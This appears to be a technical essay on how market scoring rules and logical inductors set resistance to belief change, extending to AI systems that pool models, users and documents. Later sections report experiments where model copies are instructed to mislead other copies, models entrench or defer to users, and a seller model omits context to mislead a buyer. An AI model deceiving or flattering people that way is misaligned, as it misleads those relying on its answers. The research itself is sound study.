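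The daily limits add up to less than $1. If some source could exploit the market, one of its budgeted copies could too, and the combined order's gains would grow without bound. Since the combined order can't gain $1, no source can exploit the market.

### Wealth in place of b

The algorithm looks for the price at which the sources' orders cancel out, so only other sources' money limits how far a source can move the price. This market has no b and no subsidy for any question, and the algorithm doesn't charge a source more as its purchases push the price up.

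Suppose each source bets to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth. The price is then the average of the sources' estimates, weighted by wealth. A newcomer with $10 faces established sources with $90 between them. For each of a series of statements, the newcomer estimates an 80% chance that it is true and the others estimate 50%, and 80% of the statements turn out to be true.

| Questions settled so far | Newcomer's wealth | Price on the next question |
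|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | 53.0% |
| 10 | $43.30 | 63.0% |
| 20 | $83.99 | 75.2% |

The newcomer meets less resistance as its record improves, and the reasoner's interest in the questions doesn't affect this. If nobody else trades a statement, the newcomer meets no resistance, and the price goes to 80% even if the newcomer has only a few cents. (The algorithm's tolerance could hide a very small order for a while, but it halves every day.) In an LMSR with b = $100, the same lone source would have to put up $91.63, however little anyone disagreed with it. So an inductor updates as readily as Yudkowsky could wish on uncontested questions, including important ones.

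A source's starting wealth depends on its place in the list. The first source can initially lose at most $1 in total, and the twentieth about two millionths of a dollar. The order of the list is arbitrary, so an excellent source near the end may need a long run of successes before it has any visible effect.

### Obstinate for a while, but not for ever

Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient source can exploit the prices, but this implies much else, including that prices must settle down. Suppose the price of a statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A source could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never having more than 40 cents at risk.

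A price also can't settle at 0% unless the statement can be disproved. A source with $1 could buy a share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price went to zero, the source would collect an unlimited number of shares for $1. No proof would ever rule out that they are worth $1 each, so by the paper's definition the source would exploit the market. The same argument, with selling in place of buying, shows that the price of an unprovable statement can't settle at 100%.

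Errors that an efficient source could predict also tend to disappear. In the earlier example, ten cautious sources all believed 80%, but an LMSR with b at $1,000 held the price at 53.1%. If an inductor made the same mistake on an endless series of statements, 80% of which were true, a source that bought a share in each would gain about 27 cents a share on average. The inductor must therefore correct the error, so a reasoner of this kind can't forever underweight evidence in any way that an efficient program could detect.

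The guarantee is weaker when statements with the same truth value come in long runs. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a very late digit of π determines whether all the statements in a group are true or all are false. Nobody can efficiently predict such digits, so 50% is the right probability for each statement. Yet partway through a long run of true statements, the reasoner will look badly biased. For series like this, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the average error keeps returning to zero, unless sources can find out whether earlier statements were true before they have to assign a probability to the next.

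None of this limits how long an inductor can be wrong. If we set every price to zero for the first million days, or changed the prices on any other finite number of days, the result would still be a logical inductor. No program can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose one could compute, for every statement and every target below 100%, a day by which the price must have passed the target if the statement is a theorem. The price of an unprovable statement would miss at least one of these deadlines. We could then find out whether any statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline, which no program can do in general.

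An inductor can also price claims accurately long before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. An inductor will learn to price "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" near $1 by day n, even if running the program on that input would take centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

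### What a subsidy would change

Garrabrant and colleagues say there is no obvious way to make their logical inductor work on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and they call the algorithm impractical. Sudhir's b(Q) seems to offer a way to direct it, by letting a reasoner pay more for progress on chosen statements. Sudhir's paper doesn't analyse this combination, so what follows is conjecture.

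Suppose we add an LMSR operator for each chosen statement and treat it as one more participant, which sells shares as the price rises and buys them as it falls. The algorithm would choose prices at which the sources and the operators together gain less than $1. If the operators can lose at most $500 in total, the sources can gain at most $501 in total. No source could then make unlimited profits, so the prices should still pass the test, and all the guarantees above should still hold.

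If someone eventually proves a statement, a subsidy should therefore change only the path its price takes to the limit. With b at $100 and an opening price of 50%, the operator sells about 460 shares by the time the price reaches 99%. After that, sources who know the proof push the price further. If nobody can ever prove or disprove the statement, the subsidy could also change the limit. The operator's position never closes, so a large b might permanently pull the price towards its opening value. This is hard to call an error, because two logical inductors can also settle at different prices for such a statement.

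The argument fails if the total subsidy is unlimited. An operator that opened a new question at 50% every day, always with b at $100, could pay out up to $69.31 a day forever. By the paper's definition, a source that collected this money would be exploiting the market, even though the reasoner got the information it was paying for.

It is less clear what the subsidy would achieve, because the sources in an inductor are fixed programs and a larger reward wouldn't change what they do. A subsidy would make the useful ones richer sooner and so give them more influence. In a practical version, sources might have to buy computing time out of their winnings, and b would then have the same effect as in an ordinary market.

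### True proofs in a misleading order

More simply, a reasoner could keep Bayes's rule, start with probabilities a program can calculate, and treat each new proof as evidence. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2018) shows that someone who chooses the order of the proofs can push such a reasoner's belief almost anywhere without telling it anything false.

In the simplest version, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, the reasoner is unsure about a statement x. There must be some theorem t that it gives a probability of 50% or less, assuming x is true. Otherwise its probabilities would separate all the theorems from all the statements that can be disproved, and no program can do that. The person choosing the proofs, whom Demski calls the troll, then shows the reasoner a proof that x implies t. The proof is valid but trivial, since every statement implies any theorem.

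A proof that x implies t lowers the reasoner's probability for x. Suppose x has a probability of 50%, and the reasoner assigns half of that to cases where t is false. The proof eliminates those cases and leaves the cases where x is false untouched, so x falls to 33.3%. Each further proof of this kind at least halves the odds of x. After three proofs in total that exactly halve the odds, x is at 11.1%. The troll can then raise x again with proofs that some disprovable statement implies x, and six that each double the odds bring it to 88.9%. For some statements, the troll can keep moving the probability down and up forever.

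Something similar happens to real mathematicians. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, a proof that the axiom of choice allows a ball to be cut into pieces and reassembled as two balls of the original size. People who learn of it may become less confident in the axiom.

Demski's main theorem concerns a reasoner that updates on t being provable and trusts that whatever is provable is true. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* he later called that model of limited rationality highly questionable. The simpler version doesn't need that model. A troll also doesn't need proofs that halve the odds. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* sketches an argument that trolling is fairly easy, even without the computing power to find such strong proofs. Twenty-two proofs that each cut the odds by 10% would together cut them by about 90%.

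As with the persuader who published only the favourable test, the reasoner goes wrong by ignoring how the evidence was selected, though here there may be no persuader. Demski worries more about mathematicians who troll themselves, because the order in which they happen to look for proofs could mislead them just as badly.

A reasoner that conditions directly on proofs has no b to raise, because nobody stakes anything. A logical inductor has a different defence, because sources can profit by trading against swings in its prices. A source that buys at 11 cents and sells at 89 cents gains 78 cents per swing, and as it grows richer, its orders damp the next swing. A discussion of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* describes logical induction as untrollable, though not exactly Bayesian. There is also no limit on how long this protection takes to work, so a troll could still mislead an inductor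 for a long time.

### A prior that limits the swings

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* explains Sam Eisenstat's way to stop the trolling and keep Bayes's rule. The method draws sentences one at a time from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence a probability above zero, and throws out any that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic alone. Demski had already used a similar process to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Eisenstat treated the draws as the order in which theorems are announced. When the reasoner sees the fifth proof, it updates on "the fifth sentence announced was s" instead of just on "s is true".

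This limits how far any announcement can move a belief. As long as a statement φ is undecided, it could be the next sentence drawn, so its probability is at least μ(φ). Its negation could also be next, so the probability of φ is at most 1 − μ(¬φ). If μ(φ) and μ(¬φ) are both 5%, the belief stays between 5% and 95% until φ is decided, whatever order the proofs come in. The belief also converges to a limit that depends only on which sentences are eventually announced, though their order affects the path it takes.

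Here, μ is like a fixed supply of resistance to be divided among questions. Its values must add up to 1 over all sentences, so at most ten questions can have the 5% protection on both sides, and at most fifty can have 1%. A reasoner could give the most protection to the questions it values most, which would be the nearest thing in mathematics to Sudhir's rule. But μ also forecasts which sentence will be announced next, so giving 5% each to φ and its negation means assigning at least a 10% chance that the next announcement will be one of them. A reasoner that set μ by importance would be predicting early answers to its most important questions simply because it wanted them. Unlike b, μ limits the values the belief can take, however much anyone is willing to stake.

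### When nobody can settle the bet

If a question never resolves, a source that pays $91.63 to move an LMSR price from 50% to 80% at b = $100 never gets that money back, even if it was right.

The operator could instead cancel the bets and return the deposits after some deadline. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an answer by then, whichever answer is correct. The source of the 80% test now earns $1.93 on average instead of $19.27, and a manipulator who pushes a 50% belief to 80% expects to lose $2.23 instead of $22.31. Both still have to deposit $91.63. To pay the source as much on average as before, the operator would have to raise b to $1,000, which would raise the deposit to $916.29. A source must therefore tie up more money to earn the same average reward when a question is less likely to be settled.

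Cancelling bets also fails when only one answer can ever be confirmed. Watching a program can show that it has stopped, but never that it will run forever. If the operator cancels every bet on a program that hasn't stopped, a source can push the probability that it will stop close to 100% at no risk.

In separate work, Sudhir notes that a market can handle these one-sided cases. A share in "it will stop" pays $1 if the program stops. A share in "it will never stop" pays $1 at the start, and the holder returns the dollar if the program stops. Harder cases combine the two, such as the claim that an endless board of black and white squares has at least one entirely black row. No finite search can confirm this, because every row goes on forever, or refute it, because there are always more rows.

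An inductor can price a mathematical claim, but a share in it has a settled value only if someone proves or disproves the claim. Without a proof, sources can still profit from the claim's links to other statements. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which neither of two statements can be proved, but it can be proved that at least one is true. A source that buys ten shares in each, at 20 and 30 cents, spends $5 on holdings that must be worth at least $10. Sudhir finds it unsatisfactory for a market to rely entirely on a formal theory as its source of truth, partly because this makes the method hard to use outside mathematics.

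Paying for the claim about the board by inspecting a larger square block each day can give the wrong payout every day. Under this scheme, the holder gets $1 if some row is black all the way across the block, and gives it back the next day. Suppose the first row has one black square and then only white ones, the second row has two black squares, and so on. A block of any size contains such a row, so the share always pays, although no row on the board is entirely black. Sudhir proves that no computable scheme of this general kind can work for all such claims.

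Sudhir proposes to settle the bet with a game. The holder of the share chooses how many rows to inspect, and then the issuer chooses how many columns. If the fortieth row is entirely black, the holder can ask for forty rows and win whatever the issuer does. On the misleading board, the issuer can answer forty rows with forty-one columns, which is enough to show a white square in each row. In the full market, each participant combines a trading program with a program that chooses moves. Sudhir shows that the price goes to $1 if a computable strategy wins the game for the holder, and to $0 if one wins it for the issuer. He doesn't know what happens when neither player has such a strategy.

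The market now pays for finding a black row rather than for nats of information. A source that can prove by contradiction that such a row exists, but doesn't know where, can't win the game with that proof alone and profits only if someone finds the row. Sudhir accepts this and interprets the price as the probability that someone will construct a winning answer, so the price should be lower when the row is very hard to find.

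Resistance also becomes harder to define. A holder that wins money may later have to pay it back, so its wealth is never final. Sudhir avoids this for now by making both sides commit to all their moves at once. He also suspects that an automated market maker like the LMSR would be hard to adapt, because a share's value depends partly on how well its holder plays. Until someone designs a market maker for these questions, the reasoner has no b to set.

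Many everyday questions don't even have a game to settle them. Sudhir's example is whether Bob is responsible for a murder, which means more than whether an investigation will find him responsible. He suggests that we care about such claims because they bear on things we can check, such as whether the murder rate will fall if Bob goes to jail. He leaves designing a market for such claims to future work. In the meantime, a reasoner can subsidize the questions it can check, where sources can win or lose their stakes, and draw its own conclusions about Bob from the prices.

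## Setting resistance in AI systems that combine many sources

An AI system often draws on several sources to answer a question. Internal sources include different models, copies of one model, and separate lines of reasoning within one answer. External sources are users, retrieved documents, and tool output. Sudhir treats both kinds as traders that can lose influence, and an engineer could implement this directly by running an LMSR inside the system.

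Each source would start with some credit. For each question, the system would set b in proportion to the harm a wrong decision would cause. Sources would then take turns moving a shared probability, each risking no more than a set fraction of its credit. Once the answer was known, the system would add to or subtract from each source's credit under Hanson's rule and carry the balances over to the next question. A document can't hold an account, so its gains and losses would go to the search tool or website that supplied it.

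The credit need not be money. If sources can use it only to gain influence, only the ratio of b to their balances matters. The absolute size of b also matters when sources can spend credit on something scarce, such as computing time for more reasoning. Stakes also express confidence as a number. A small pilot, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), points out that other software can use a bet more easily than a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure".

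### Three sources and two upgrades

Suppose a company's AI system advises it on software upgrades. The first question is whether an upgrade will break the billing system. Installing a bad upgrade or delaying a good one would cost $1,400, so at a starting belief of 50%, knowing the answer is worth $700. The company offers about a tenth of that by setting b at $100, which limits its loss to $69.31. The next question is about an upgrade to the payroll system, where mistakes cost twice as much, so the company sets b at $200.

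A language model gives each upgrade an 80% chance of failing. A search tool's documents suggest 20%, and an engineer who uses the system thinks 70%. Each source starts with $100 and may risk half its balance on any question. They trade in the order shown. After the first round of trading, the company delays the billing upgrade and tries it on a copy of the system, where it fails.

| | Language model | Search tool | Engineer |
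|---|---|---|---|
| Billing: amount risked | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Billing: belief after the trade | 69.7% | 42.3% | 65.0% |
| Balance after the upgrade fails | $133.18 | $50.00 | $143.02 |
| Payroll: amount risked | $66.59 | $25.00 | $71.51 |
| Payroll: belief after the trade | 64.2% | 56.6% | 69.7% |
| Balance if the upgrade works | $66.59 | $88.18 | $71.51 |

The search tool lowers the belief by 27 percentage points on the billing question but by less than 8 on the payroll question. If it had kept its original balance, it could have lowered the payroll belief by 14 points, to 50.0%. So, as Sudhir predicts, doubling b roughly halved the tool's influence, and its earlier mistake halved it again.

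If the payroll upgrade works, the search tool ends with the highest balance of the three. Influence swings this much because the sources bet half their balances, even though two answers are little evidence of who is reliable. Limiting bets to a tenth of a balance per question would make balances a steadier record of reliability. The trading order matters too. The engineer earned more than the language model on the billing question, despite being less confident, because she bought after the search tool had lowered the price. The system could vary the order or allow several rounds of trading. The company also has to test the upgrades it delays, or it will never find out who was right about them.

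### Reasoning that reinforces itself

A language model's step-by-step reasoning is an internal source that can move its belief. As in the movement test, a Bayesian's present belief shouldn't predict which way it will move next. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds for language models. Six models reasoned about forecasting questions, opinions posted on a debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. Another model read the reasoning and estimated the belief expressed at each stage.

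The Martingale Score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in a belief from its starting value. For a Bayesian, the expected slope is zero. A positive slope means that the higher a belief starts, the more it tends to rise, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. They found positive scores in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions when models reasoned alone. The average score per step of reasoning was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. With a score of 0.1 at each of five steps, two beliefs that began 10 points apart would end 16 points apart.

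Errors in reading the models' beliefs are unlikely to explain this, because if the judge overstates a starting belief, the next reading will tend to be lower, which pushes the slope below zero. Forecasts were less accurate in setups with scores further from zero. At a score of zero, they were slightly better than always answering 50%, and at 0.04 they were worse. Telling models to think critically barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

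A high b keeps a belief near its starting point, whereas an entrenched model moves further in the direction it already leans. Requiring the model's reasoning to stake something could therefore help. Suppose the evidence supports 70%, but the model reasons its way to 90% without learning anything new. With b at $100, that line of reasoning would risk $109.86 and lose $15.37 on average, so it would lose influence over many questions. Raising b would slow the move to 90%, but it would equally slow a justified move to 50%. He and colleagues studied how models reason internally, not how they respond to new external evidence, so their results don't establish that entrenched models would reject a good argument from someone else.

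### Users who push back

He and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models may put pleasing a user, or agreeing with a majority, ahead of the truth. This is a particular risk when a user objects to an answer without giving a reason. Even so, a model shouldn't ignore such an objection. Suppose it is 90% confident in its answer, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. By Bayes's rule, an objection should lower its confidence to 75%. Repeating the objection adds almost no evidence, because people who object once will often object again. A model that treated every repetition as new evidence would fall to 50% after the second objection and 25% after the third.

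Under an LMSR with b set to $100, the user would have to risk $18.23 for the first of those moves, $40.55 for the second and $69.31 for the third. Stakes therefore discourage repeating an objection more than raising it the first time. More resistance helps when the user has no further reason to offer.

Tying resistance to importance does harm when the user knows something the system doesn't. Suppose a travel assistant assigns a 5% probability to a user's flight leaving on Tuesday, but she has the ticket and is 99% sure that it does. If she can risk $50, she can raise the system's probability to 99% when b, which sets the resistance, is $10, but only to 42.4% when b is $100 and 9.6% when b is $1,000. Missing a flight is expensive, so a system that ties b to importance would set it high and resist her report most when she most needs the system to accept it. The system should instead weigh her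 report by how she knows, or ask to see the ticket.

Long conversations raise a related problem, because each message can shift the model slightly. He et al. cite findings that models don't follow Bayes's rule when updating their beliefs about a user's preferences over several rounds, and that the arrangement of examples in a prompt affects their behaviour. A high b is a weak defence against slow drift if many different sources each make a small push, because no single source has to risk much. The system can protect itself better by keeping the original evidence and recomputing its belief from scratch.

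### Majorities and copies

Agents in a group can also sway each other. In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's arguments and revise their answers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with an LMSR in which b was $100. Ten copies of a small language model chose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. In the market, each copy started with $100 and carried its winnings and losses from one question to the next. The researchers instructed some copies to mislead the others.

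| Misleading copies | Debate accuracy | Market accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 74.0% | 67.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 67.3% | 59.2% |
| 8 of 10 | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| 9 of 10 | 44.0% | 59.6% |

One copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time. Debate did better than the market when at least half the copies were honest, but with nine misleading copies it did worse than a coin toss. The debaters were evidently poor at telling good arguments from bad ones once most were bad. More resistance should help in that situation and hurt when the majority is right. But b was $100 in all these tests, so they don't show how much of the market's advantage came from resistance.

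Another result that seems to favour the market depended on a rule given to the misleading copies. Begin and colleagues told these copies to skip any trade when the price already strongly favoured the honest answer. With nine misleading copies, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 75.2%. Begin and colleagues attribute this to the high cost of overturning a consensus in an LMSR. But the copies were instructed not to trade against a strong consensus, and a determined manipulator with plenty of credit would not be bound by that instruction.

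Honest copies have a different weakness. Markets with 5, 10, 20 or 40 honest copies were right between 66% and 70% of the time, no better than one copy alone, because the copies tended to make the same mistakes. If each pair of N sources has an error correlation of ρ, Begin and colleagues estimate the number of independent forecasters they are worth as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The correlation between honest copies was about 0.70, so ten of them are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand are also worth about 1.4, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

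The market price doesn't account for the fact that the copies together have little more evidence than any one has alone. In the experiment, each copy spends a fraction of its wealth equal to the gap between its confidence and the price. If all ten start with $100 and are 95% confident in the same answer, the first moves the price from 50% to 68.1%, and the tenth brings it to 89.7%, even though one copy is right only about 70% of the time.

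Raising b is a poor remedy. Suppose ten copies and one independent source can each risk $20, and the independent source disagrees with the copies. The table shows how far the copies can raise the belief from 50%, and how far the independent source can then lower it.

| Arrangement | After the copies | After the independent source |
|---|---|---|
| b = $100, $20 for each copy | 93.2% | 76.3% |
| b = $1,000, $20 for each copy | 59.1% | 57.9% |
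| b = $100, $20 shared by all the copies | 59.1% | 48.4% |

Raising b limits the copies' influence but leaves the independent source with almost none. Making the copies share one stake limits them just as much, while letting the independent source offset their influence. This is similar to protecting against false identities by giving newcomers a fixed total to share, but it requires a way to identify which sources are copies.

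Different models also share errors, though fewer than copies of one model do. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between models from four developers, which makes ten sources equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without lowering the market's accuracy.

Part of the similarity comes from preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to produce answers that people or other models rate higher. In one model with 70 billion parameters, this stage raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1% and the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75. So training that improves a source can make additional copies of it less useful.

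### Stakes compared with simple averages

Copies have more to offer each other when they have seen different evidence. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, test a way to find out which one has seen something useful. Each model reports a probability and a wager, w, and the system averages the probabilities with the wagers as weights. Once the answer is known, the model receives

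w × (its score − the others' score − c·w),

where c is a positive constant and the scores come from a proper scoring rule. A model that expects to outscore the others by A will gain wA − cw² on average. This is greatest when w = A/(2c), so its best wager is proportional to its expected advantage. A model that expects to do worse than the others should wager nothing. Since its own probability affects only its own score, it also does best to report that probability honestly.

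In the experiments, each model had a small attached network that learned from past payments how much to wager. In one test, eight copies of a medical model answered questions about research findings, but only one randomly chosen copy saw the relevant abstract. A simple average of the copies' predictions was right 67.2% of the time, and an average weighted by wager was right 87.1% of the time. A copy with the abstract is right 87.6% of the time by itself, so weighting by wager did nearly as well as always picking the informed copy.

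The gains were smaller when four different models answered without documents. Wagers raised accuracy from 76.5% to 81.2% on one set of medical questions, where the best single model scored 79.8%. On two sets of general questions, wagers beat the simple average by about two points but scored slightly below the best single model.

Luo and colleagues also tested what happens when one model receives an irrelevant document, a randomly chosen abstract. The figures show accuracy for four models.

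| Weighting | One model has the relevant abstract | Another model also has an irrelevant one |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 76.5% | 74.6% |
| By each model's stated confidence | 77.3% | 71.4% |
| By wagers | 82.1% | 81.2% |

Here the irrelevant document distorted the confidence weights most. It distorted the wagers less because the networks had learned from experience when a document was likely to help, so the system could partly distinguish good reasons for changing its belief from bad ones. A deliberately planted false document would be a harder test than a random abstract, because whoever planted it would try to make it look relevant.

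In Luo and colleagues' design, halving c doubles every model's best wager and its expected reward. To get a given share of the influence, a model must then wager twice as much, and it can lose twice as much. As in Sudhir's argument, price and resistance rise together. But if every model has enough to double its wager, the shares and the final belief stay the same. The design has no starting belief that a larger reward could make harder to change.

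Other experiments set the weights without using stakes. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for probabilities on questions from the prediction site Manifold. On the 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, their simple average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A weighted combination, fitted to 160 earlier questions, scored 0.241. It beat the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so the improvement came from large gains on some of them.

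The combination gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so it lowered its own forecast when those models raised theirs. A market would instead take away those models' credit and lose the information in their mistakes unless another source learned to bet against them. Models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights, with a correlation of 0.48, while accuracy hardly mattered. With only 15 models, this correlation could be due to chance. Human traders forecast much better than the models. Even their prices from the date a model's training data ended had, on average, about half the model's Brier score.

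Adding sources to a pool doesn't necessarily improve it. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) divided 70 language models into 16 overlapping or separate comparisons and looked for pairs of weaker models that could match the strongest.

With learned weights, a pair of weaker models beat the strongest model in 11 of the 16 and came within 5% of its Brier score in the other five. Adding more models did not consistently help.

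Stakes also can't make up for agents' failure to understand one another's trades. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, three agents each received part of the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question, then traded in an LMSR. Every question was separable, so by Ostrovsky's theorem, rational traders should have reached the right answer at any b. In the first 1,772 markets, the median price of the right answer was almost $1 in the two easiest designs, 73 cents in a harder one and 50 cents in the hardest, which required agents to reason several steps deep about what the others knew.

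When the experiment continued in April 2026, more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better in the three easier designs. They failed about as often in the hardest design, but tended to stay near 50%, whereas earlier models had settled confidently on the wrong answer. Telling agents which conditions had helped in past markets didn't improve their results. A higher b would increase the profit from interpreting a trade correctly, but it wouldn't give an agent the ability to do so.

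### When no answer arrives

A source can't reuse its credit while its bets remain open. In Takagi's *When Markets Fail to Beat Intuition*, two simple programs with 100 tokens each traded on 35 research claims, and the bets settled only at the end. The market ranked the claims less accurately than did the confidence scores from the AI system that had produced the claims, and prices moved slowly even though b was only 8 tokens. A program that spread its tokens evenly would have fewer than three per claim, enough to move a price from 50% to about 65%. The programs also had the same evidence, so neither one's trades could give the other much new information.

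If no outside answer will ever arrive, the system needs another way to settle stakes. Evidence markets can settle them using the evidence that sources submit. Sudhir's proposals for training language models instead use the judgment of a buyer who has heard from several sources.

The earliest of them, *reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback*, starts from a problem with selling information. A buyer can't judge information without seeing it, and once she has seen it she has no need to pay. A language model can get around this by reading the information for her, deciding whether to buy it, and keeping no memory of it if it decides not to. During training, a model would sell information to human raters in this way and receive its profit as a reward.

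*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) also proposes building an AI system as a market of smaller agents, which could be language models. The agents bid for the right to take the next action, and none can bid more than its wealth. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, then collects any reward its action earns and the next winner's bid. This market has no b, and as in a logical inductor, the only resistance an agent meets comes from the other agents' wealth.

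*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) illustrates how easy it is to mislead a buyer who judges information as soon as she reads it. In its example, a persuasive claim raises the buyer's estimate of an event's probability from 10% to 40%, but further context would lower it to 20%. If she values information by the logarithmic rule with b = 1, the claim alone seems to be worth 0.31, while the claim and the context together are worth 0.04, so a seller who knows both will leave out the context.

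Their solution is to let further copies of the model add information until no copy predicts a gain from adding more. The buyer then revalues each contribution using everything she has learned. In this example the payments come from an LMSR that settles at the buyer's final belief, because no true answer is available. At her final estimate of 20%, the misleading claim was worth −0.05 and the context 0.09. A copy that predicts another will correct it therefore has a reason to include the context itself.

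This protection works only if some copy can identify what is wrong with the claim. All the copies have the same information, so if the model is wrong about something, none of them will correct it and the buyer will reward the mistake. The paper includes a working server for buying and selling information, but it doesn't train a model with the method. Sudhir lists training of this kind among his current projects.

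The method can also fail when a true claim is expensive to defend. In another of the paper's examples, a true claim would improve the buyer's decision by 1 unit. A second piece of information cheaply but wrongly discredits it, and providing the evidence to restore it costs 100 units. No copy will pay 100 to earn 1, so none makes the true claim. If the decision mattered 200 times as much, restoring the claim would earn 200 units, and a copy could afford to defend it. In this case, valuing the question more makes it easier for a true claim to change the buyer's mind.
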